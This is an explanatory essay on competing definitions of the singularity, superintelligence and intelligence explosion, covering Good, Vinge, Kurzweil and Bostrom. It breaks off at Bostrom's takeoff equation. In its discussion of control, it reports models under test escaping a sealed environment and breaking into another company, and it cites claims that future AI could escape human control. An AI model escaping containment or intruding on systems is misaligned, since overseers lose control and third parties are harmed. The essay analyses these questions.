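# Is superintelligence or a technological singularity imminent? The claims, the evidence and the missing definitions

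## What do "singularity" and "superintelligence" mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technical progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow. Most versions of the prediction depend on superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than any person. In late 2026, the heads of some AI companies say the singularity has begun, and many researchers deny it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that when Elon Musk made a similar announcement in November, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that this was an odd sort of superintelligence, since it still could not drive a car in all conditions.

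### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. The term has no agreed threshold, because nobody has settled how many tasks count as "most" or which person to compare the system with.

Superintelligence is a higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it exceeds humans in only one domain. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building such systems, defines superintelligence similarly, as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark said that a cluster of AIs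 smarter than all eight billion people together would "certainly count". That is a much higher standard than outperforming each person individually, since people working together routinely design and build things no individual could, such as airliners.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. This can mean a program rewriting its own code, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can also run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

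Writers differ on how much human work the term allows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. He also counts small examples going back ten years, such as AI that found better methods for training neural networks. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserved "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not met that standard in August 2026, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers.

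An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating until it yields superintelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. The better machine could then do the same, though Good left this step implicit.

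Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count such a process as an explosion if it squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead requires the loop to be strong enough that AI progress accelerates even if companies add no computing hardware and no human researchers. According to that paper, some version of the loop already runs, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion.

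"Singularity" is the loosest of these words. In physics it marks a point where the equations stop making sense, as those of relativity do at the centre of a black hole. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from autumn 2026, traces the technological use to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann and to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that superhuman machines would force people to discard their old models of the world. Usage then spread. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives a sorting by the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky into three schools:

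- Accelerating change, which he links with the inventor Ray Kurzweil: information technology grows exponentially, and one can project the trend forward.
- The event horizon, linked with Vinge: people cannot foresee what minds cleverer than their own will do.
- The intelligence explosion, linked with Good: a mind that improves itself gets better at improving itself.

Some people who use the word "singularity" don't belong to a school of thought about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended a product launch in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* reported his later explanation that the word, in his interpretation, "means the era that we're in". If that is the whole definition, his claim is true regardless of what AI systems can do.

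### How one can arrive without another

Good's argument joins these things in a chain, but they need not come together. A company could build AGI and still find that scarce computers and slow experiments limit the pace of research. Recursive self-improvement could double the pace of AI research and then hold it there, which would be a large change but not an explosion. Superintelligence could also come after decades of ordinary human research.

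Several recent models of an intelligence explosion track efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do, rather than intelligence. If efficiency rises a hundredfold, a company has a hundred times as many artificial researchers, each as clever as before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and says that there is still no model of an actual *intelligence* explosion. He treats the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI workers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

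Superintelligence might arrive without a singularity. Chan and colleagues, who on the whole urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, concede that generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology by much. Specialised materials need supply chains, regulators must give approval, and experiments take time. For example, a more intelligent designer can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Chan and colleagues also expect that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally. Vinge thought that brain-computer interfaces might produce the greater-than-human minds, so a singularity in his sense does not strictly require AI to become superhuman on its own.

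OpenAI uses "singularity" and "superintelligence" differently. Altman said in July that the company was "in the singularity". Four months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still described superintelligence as something that "we look ahead to". According to Musk, the two had arrived together.

### Four kinds of claim

People use "singularity" and "superintelligence" to make at least four different claims: that a system has reached a certain level of ability, that a self-improving process is running, that progress has reached a certain speed, and that people can no longer predict or control events. Evidence that would settle one of these claims often has little bearing on the others.

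Claims about ability, such as Musk's "superintelligence has arrived", compare machines with people. LeCun's reply made the same kind of comparison, pointing to driving and to robots that cannot match an eight-year-old. Both can be right about their examples. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV event in October that some models already performed at a superhuman level in specific fields but struggled with tasks people find fairly easy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Her statement is compatible with Turner's because it concerns the breadth of the systems' abilities.

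Claims about process concern what produces the improvement. In *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected Altman's remark partly because a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, stay frozen once training ends. The model learns nothing from what it does, and making a smarter one takes another training run. This is a good objection to the idea of a single program that grows cleverer as it runs. It is a much weaker objection to a loop in which one generation of models writes the code and runs the experiments for the next, because the improvement then happens from one model to the next.

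A claim about speed has to name what is speeding up, and authors choose different things. Chan and colleagues mean progress in AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about science and technology as a whole, with decades of development compressed "into years or months". Hassabis has estimated an impact of "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Read literally, that means ten times the change in a tenth of the time, or a hundred times the rate. AI research could accelerate enormously for some years before medicine or manufacturing saw a similar acceleration.

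Claims about control are closest to what Vinge meant, but they mix being unable to predict something with being unable to control it. The programmer of a chess engine cannot foresee its moves but can still switch it off. In its November statement, OpenAI says only that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". It therefore proposes limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people, which makes sense only if superintelligence and human control can coexist. Control can also fail with systems that do not outperform people at everything. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a containment failure in which models under test had escaped a sealed environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

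A single statement can make all four claims. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he added that coming models could vastly outperform the best humans, automate AI research and improve themselves, dramatically accelerate work in biology, weapons and economics, and escape human control. He was responding to a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but the other three claims need separate evidence.

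### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument about speed depends on the difference between two kinds of growth curve. In exponential growth, a quantity doubles in a fixed time. If each doubling takes 10 years, the quantity is 2 times its starting size after 10 years, 4 times after 20 and about a thousand times after a century. It keeps doubling forever, but it is finite at every date.

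Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, each doubling uses up half of the time that remains until year 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The twentieth doubling, which takes the quantity past a million times its starting size, ends about ten minutes before the 20 years are up. At year 20 the formula gives infinity, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

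A standard equation covers both cases. Write *A* for the capability of AI systems, however one measures it:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *k* is a constant, and *r* expresses how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. When *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. When *r* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the speed, and the curve is hyperbolic. The example in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before has *r* = 2, but the curve also reaches infinity in a finite time when *r* is only slightly above 1. With *r* = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 10 years, the curve reaches infinity after roughly 149 years.

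Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, depending on the equation. If the right side is *A* log(*A*), growth outruns every exponential and doubling times shrink for ever, yet *A* stays finite at every date. Much the same happens if successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, because these times shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

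| Size, compared with the start | Years, if every doubling takes 10 | Years, if doublings take 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 ... | Years, if doublings take 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 times | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 times | 30 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| About 1,000 times | 100 | 29.3 | 19.98 |
| About 1 million times | 200 | 36 | Just under 20 |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 20 |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something will probably stop the process first, just as crowding eventually stops a population from growing exponentially. A hyperbola could still describe the process well for a short time and over a huge range of capability. If the ceiling in the last column were a million times the starting level, the formula would wrongly predict an infinite value but still describe nearly all the growth that people experienced before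 the ceiling.

An exponential curve, by contrast, has no special point, so anyone who derives a date for the singularity from exponential trends, as Kurzweil does with 2045, must separately define what level of technology would count as one.

### What "imminent" can mean

Forecast dates vary as much as definitions do. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI may come "as soon as next year", meaning 2027. Turner's estimate in October was a year to 18 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a range of 1 to 10 years, and people use "soon" for both. Others say "within our lifetimes", which for a person aged 30 in 2026 could mean the 2070s and gives a government almost nothing to plan by.

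Forecasters who seem to disagree about a date are sometimes dating different events. In the CBS News article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that AI would take years, if not decades, to comprehensively match human skills. He was forecasting something close to AGI, but his forecast appears beside the AI Futures Project's range for superintelligence. Common Dreams quoted Geoffrey Hinton's warning that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, which is a deadline for legislation. Someone could accept that deadline and still expect superintelligence much later, if laws take a long time to write or companies become harder to restrain.

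The shape of growth affects how much warning people would get. On the hyperbolic curve with 20 years to run, the quantity has only doubled by year 10 and quadrupled by year 15. Someone tracking only the level would see steady, unremarkable progress for the first 15 years. The warning sign would be a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, but even that would not show whether the curve was the kind that reaches infinity at a finite date.

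## What did Good, Vinge and Kurzweil claim?

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This argument takes up only a few sentences of a long paper that is mostly about the brain.

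Good's argument depends heavily on his definition. He did not have to show that a machine that excels at calculation will also be good at engineering, because he called a machine ultraintelligent only if it excelled at everything. But an explosion requires a first machine that improves on human designs and then successors that each improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, to keep the process going. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that one designs a successor 5% better, the next manages 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would be better than its designer, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first, and Good's definition does not rule this out.

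The argument also contains no date. Separately, Good wrote that it was more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a sentence Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also believed that people would first need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Much of his paper therefore develops a theory of how groups of neurons store and recall meaning.

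Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Forty years later, Ray Kurzweil quoted this passage at the start of a section of his own book, but ended the quotation just before that condition.

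### Vinge's unpredictable future

The word "singularity" entered this subject through the mathematician Stan Ulam's 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he gave neither a date nor a mechanism for the singularity. Vinge notes that von Neumann still seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

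Vinge presented his own paper at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could do the same.
- The link between computers and people could become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

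The first three depend largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades. Vinge relied mainly on that trend when he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. His friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this in "the next thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

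To describe what comes next, Vinge starts from Good's argument and adds a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because the only way to test a change is to live with it. People can test changes in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what the world would be like a month or two afterwards, or even a day or two.

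Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is qualitatively better. He doubted that speed alone could produce the second kind, because a dog's mind running very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life might never arrive at a human insight. Ord draws a similar distinction when he complains that recent models of an intelligence explosion describe more artificial workers, not cleverer ones.

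Vinge is best known for claiming that nobody can foresee what follows the singularity, which he described as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He cannot have meant this without exception, because he went on to make predictions. He expected minds to exchange information at enormous rates and to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he argued that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail. A contributor to an online debate, *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, defended the more modest position that simpler beings can model the parts of human behaviour that matter to their survival without understanding the rest, so people might be able to do the same with superhuman minds. On that view, people could foresee, for example, that such minds would compete for resources, but not what they would build with them.

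Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Machines would be very powerful, but nothing would "wake up". He thought this might happen if the philosophers who deny that machines can think were right, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In the second case, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain, while the optimists at a workshop he cites estimated a factor of no more than a thousand.

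### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge needed a hardware trend only to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive. Kurzweil made the trend itself the centre of the theory. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets it out in steps that run roughly as follows:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process yields better methods, and these help to create the next stage. Engineers use today's computers to design faster ones, for instance. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially.
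2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money and people, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
3. Any single method follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, and levels off when it has exhausted its potential.
4. A new method then takes over, and the successive S-curves join into one continuing exponential.

Kurzweil applies this to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as its continuation. His best example is computing, where electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth of these methods, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He plotted 49 twentieth-century machines by the computing speed that $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years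 before 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

His mathematical model has two assumptions. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a speed proportional to *V*. Each therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which makes the growth exponential. He then adds *N*, the amount that people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially:

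d*W*/d*t* = *cNW*

Here *c* is a constant. Since *N* keeps rising, so does the growth rate of *W*, and the result is a "double exponential". (Kurzweil's assumptions lead to this result, although the final formula he prints grows more slowly.) Like Ord's case in which growth is proportional to *A* log(*A*), a double exponential stays finite at every date.

The model fits Kurzweil's data on computers reasonably well. But it relies on the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to available computing power. If each improvement in chips is harder to find than the last, knowledge could grow more slowly than computing power, and the acceleration could fade even as spending rises.

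### How he gets to 2029 and 2045

To turn a computing trend into a date for AI, Kurzweil has to estimate how much computation a brain performs. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. For the whole human race he multiplied again by 10 billion people. His model then gave these dates:

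| Computing power equal to | Calculations per second | Year when it costs $1,000 | Year when it costs one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 | 2059 |

By 2005 Kurzweil had settled on about 10^16 calculations per second for a brain, and in his questions and answers about that year's book he expected $1,000 to buy this much computing power by 2020. He acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an error of that size moves the date by less than seven years. Even the shortfall Vinge feared, a factor of ten billion, would take only about 33 years to close. This tolerance for error is a strength of the argument, as long as the doublings continue.

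Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected researchers to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, mainly by working out how the brain operates. He predicted that a computer with both the hardware and the software would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, conversing by text so well that people could not tell it from a person. He had already given 2029 as the date in a 1999 book, and he kept it in 2024.

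Kurzweil considers human-level AI "just the precursor" to the singularity, because a machine that matches a person does not yet add much to the total amount of intelligence. He places the singularity later, when machines redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles and unaided people can no longer keep up. He dates it to 2045 by comparing the computing hardware that people make in a year with all human brains.

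*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times that amount, so each year's new machines add at least 10^26 calculations per second. This roughly equals the capacity of all living human brains, but Kurzweil does not consider the change profound enough to be the singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, and the same annual spending adds a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil calls this the singularity.

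Going from 10^17 to 10^26 between the early 2030s and 2045 takes thirty doublings, or about one every six months. If the doubling time stayed at a year, the rise would take thirty years, until the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the second level of growth in Kurzweil's law, in which doublings keep getting shorter. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 restatement, Kurzweil puts the current doubling time at about sixteen months, a pace at which the thirty doublings would take forty years.

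Kurzweil predicts that people and machines will merge by 2045. In 2005 he expected microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries to connect it to computers and extend its powers. By the time of the singularity there would be no distinction between human and machine, and in his view the resulting civilisation would still be human. In his 2024 version, people link the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and by 2045 they have extended their minds "many millions-fold". In Good's account, by contrast, machines leave human intelligence behind. Kurzweil's singularity depends on the merger, so if the brain interfaces did not work, superhuman AI could arrive on schedule without the singularity he describes.

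### The objections and his replies

Besides the data on computers, Kurzweil charts milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, plotting how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. With both scales logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line, which he reads as continual acceleration. But the line may depend on which events he chose. Theodore Modis, a physicist who had himself worked on such milestones, reviewed Kurzweil's book for a forecasting journal. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he criticized Kurzweil more broadly for neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty.

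Kurzweil responded in the book to the charge that the trend reflects one man's choice of events. He combined fifteen lists of important events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the same trend appeared. He also cited Modis, who had grouped the events on such lists into 28 clusters and found the same progression. This answers the charge, but it is less effective against a bias that all the compilers share. Because they live in the present, they know the last few centuries in far more detail than the last few million years. The lists are also not fully independent, since two of the fifteen are by Modis.

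The line has another problem, which choosing different lists would not fix. On Kurzweil's chart, complex cells appear two billion years after life begins, which is about half the time from the origin of life to the present. The World Wide Web appears 14 years after the personal computer, which is about half the time from the personal computer to his book. If every gap takes up half of the time remaining before the present, the gaps shrink like doublings that take 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and infinitely many of them fit in before the present. Taken literally, the chart puts the singularity at whatever date the chart is drawn. It therefore cannot support a singularity in 2045, and Kurzweil does not use it to calculate that date.

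Modis agrees that change accelerated but thinks the curve is S-shaped. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student's critique of Kurzweil, reports from Modis's review that growth that looks exponential at first usually levels off. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis placed the steepest point of the curve around 1990. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he later pointed out that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and said that none had appeared. His own S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033. But whether a milestone has appeared too depends on who picks the milestones. Kurzweil counts smartphones among the signs that progress has kept accelerating, and someone else could well count them as a milestone.

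Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that another technology then takes over, as had happened at least four times in computing when he wrote. He also rejects the comparison with rabbits, whose numbers grow rapidly in a new habitat until they run out of food. He argues that technology creates better tools for its own next stage, and that the physical limits of computation are more than a century away. Even if he is right about those limits, four replacements are a small basis for a law. The next technology also has to arrive on time. A gap of fifteen years between two technologies would hardly show on a chart that covers a century, but it would delay his date for the singularity from 2045 to 2060.

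Other critics say that exponential growth contains no singular moment. Kurzweil agrees. He wrote in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite, and in 2024 that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical to grasp with present intelligence. Bess, in *Appendix L* of his own book, objects that the argument still becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil says that the twentieth century achieved as much as 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the world would make the same progress again in 14 years and then in seven. If the intervals went on halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's theory does not require this. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he holds, successive 20-year portions take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no upper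 limit.

Nothing in the curve marks out a date, so Kurzweil sometimes appeals to its "knee", the place where it seems to turn upwards. In 2005 he thought that technology was just reaching the knee, and in 2024 he wrote that the steep part had begun in the early 2020s. But the knee's position depends on the scale of the chart, and extending the vertical axis to fit later, larger values moves it to the right. The date of 2045 therefore depends on the comparison with human brains. AI Impacts sees no reason why the decisive change should come when new hardware equals a billion times all human intelligence. If the hardware only had to equal all human intelligence, the date would be in the early 2030s. AI Impacts suggests that the billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened.

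The objection about software is the most serious because it also affects Kurzweil's 2029 prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports the view of neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to reverse-engineer a brain. The magazine says Kurzweil trusts Moore's law to solve this problem, but that is not quite his position. He calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he argues separately that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially. He wrote that the resolution of brain scans doubled every year and that researchers already had working models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

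Kurzweil often cites the critics of the Human Genome Project, who expected it to take a century or more because so little of the genome had been read in the early years. It took about fifteen years. The comparison supports his case about scanning the brain more than his case about understanding it. A genome has a known number of letters, so researchers can measure how much work remains, but nobody can say what fraction of the brain's methods they have understood, and doubling the scanning data need not double the insight. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil shows software to be improving fast "in some sense" but never relates that progress to his timeline for hardware.

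In 2024 Kurzweil kept the date of 2029 but credited the recent breakthroughs in AI to new algorithms and large amounts of data. He may still be right about the year, but that would provide little support for the brain-scanning argument he originally used to reach it.

### Three schools that contradict each other

Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes three schools, whose standard representatives are Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. He gives each school a core claim, roughly the idea it is known for, and a strong claim. The core claims support each other, and a person can believe all three, but the strong claims conflict over what happens in the years after AI surpasses people.

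| School | Strong claim | The years after AI surpasses people |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise dates | The curves continue, and one can read later dates off them |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Only a mind at least as intelligent can foresee what a superhuman mind will do | Nobody can predict anything about them |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size | Progress leaves the old curve and shoots up towards physical limits |

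Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law. Such a forecast assumes that people can predict a world run by superhuman minds, which contradicts the event horizon claim. It also assumes that these minds improve computers no faster than human engineers did, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. Kurzweil makes this type of forecast when he says that by the end of the century machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, because if nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, nobody can be sure that it will choose to build a better one, let alone how quickly.

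The conflicts begin only once AI surpasses people. Vinge could therefore use the hardware trend to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence and then decline to extend it further. Kurzweil does extend it, but the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045 are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which machines that reach human level in 2029 and redesign themselves at electronic speed should not need that long. Kurzweil does expect machines to redesign themselves, but he thinks this will allow the existing acceleration to continue after human designers become too slow to sustain it, whereas a strong intelligence explosion would break away from the trend. As AI systems take over most of the design work, Kurzweil's view therefore predicts that measures of progress will stay on their existing path, while the strong version predicts that they will rise well above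 it.

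## What did Bostrom claim?

Kurzweil took his dates from growth curves. Bostrom (2014) opens *Superintelligence* with a similar pattern but gives it little weight. The economist Robin Hanson had estimated that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom says there are stronger reasons than this pattern to take machine superintelligence seriously.

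He also drops the word "singularity" within a few pages, writing that people had used it in too many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He keeps Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but does not argue that one is near. He asks how one could happen, how fast it would go and what it would mean for people.

### The definition and its gaps

Bostrom tentatively defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". He deliberately leaves open what form the intellect takes and whether it is conscious. It could be a computer program, a simulated brain or a network of people. He grants that consciousness might matter a great deal morally, but he focuses on what would bring about superintelligence and what it would then do.

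The definition also has more troublesome gaps. It doesn't specify how much better "greatly" means, how many failures "virtually all" allows, or whose interest determines the "domains of interest". LeCun's complaint about driving counts against a system only if driving is one of those domains. A chapter later, Bostrom describes superintelligence as greatly outperforming "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", and admits that this is "still quite vague". The new wording raises the standard from humans to the best humans, but reduces the breadth from virtually all domains to many. A machine that outdid every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but was very bad at judging people might meet the second description but not the first.

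Bostrom adds a qualifier for narrower systems, such as an "engineering superintelligence" that would vastly outperform the best engineers and perhaps do nothing else. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, count the chess computer Deep Blue among these narrow superintelligences, along with AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. A model that surpassed all mathematicians would likewise be a mathematical superintelligence. Musk's claim has no such qualifier, so it would need evidence from many other fields.

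### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. His example is a planet with today's technology and a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive at once.
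- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. It would surpass people by at least as much as people surpass chimpanzees or dolphins.

In the models that Ord criticises, the number of artificial researchers grows but their ability does not. Such growth could therefore still lead to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, in its collective form. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, but he also thinks that some problems may be beyond any number of ordinary minds, much as an office full of hack writers might never produce a great novel. If designing a cleverer mind is one of those problems, adding more artificial researchers would not produce the quality form.

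### Five routes

Bostrom considers five ways of reaching superintelligence and thinks that having several makes it more likely that one will work. He expects artificial intelligence to get there first, though he finds it very hard to judge how long that will take. The next candidate is whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run a copy on a computer. He thinks this would probably succeed eventually, because it depends more on better scanners and computers than on new theory. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he suggests that the two routes could also merge, with programmers borrowing a few basic principles from the brain without copying its biological details.

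He expects less from the other three. Parents could select embryos for genes linked to intelligence, but the children would take decades to grow up and would be weakly superintelligent at best. Better networks and organisations raise humanity's collective ability slowly, by perhaps a couple of percent a year. He thinks brain-computer interfaces are an unlikely source of superintelligence, whereas Kurzweil's singularity depends on them.

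One calculation in the book shows that the argument for the possibility of superintelligence gives little indication of when it might arrive. Evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers might repeat the process by simulating it. Bostrom estimates that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second to simulate a billion years of activity in the world's nervous systems within one year. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3 × 10^16. At the pace he gives, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, another century of progress would only just reach the bottom of that range.

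Engineers could search far more efficiently than natural selection does, but Bostrom cannot say whether this would cut the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. The estimate could also be much too low. Anyone asking how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so its appearance here does not show that evolution usually produces it. He concludes that the argument is almost no help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

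### How fast a takeoff could be

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from a machine about as capable as an ordinary adult to one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to write treaties and test policies. A moderate one lasts months or years, so governments could respond, but mostly through existing institutions. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people could do little beyond what they had prepared in advance.

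Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable. He concedes that a moderate or fast takeoff would have no precedent, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. His claim is about how long the takeoff would last, not when it would start, so someone could believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect it to become superintelligent within a week.

The start of a takeoff is also hard to date when a machine's abilities are uneven. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads enormously fast and remembers far more than a person but knows much less, and he counts it as "roughly human-equivalent" overall. People who weigh those strengths and weaknesses differently could disagree by years about when the takeoff began.

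### The equation

To analyse the speed of a takeoff, Bostrom writes:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

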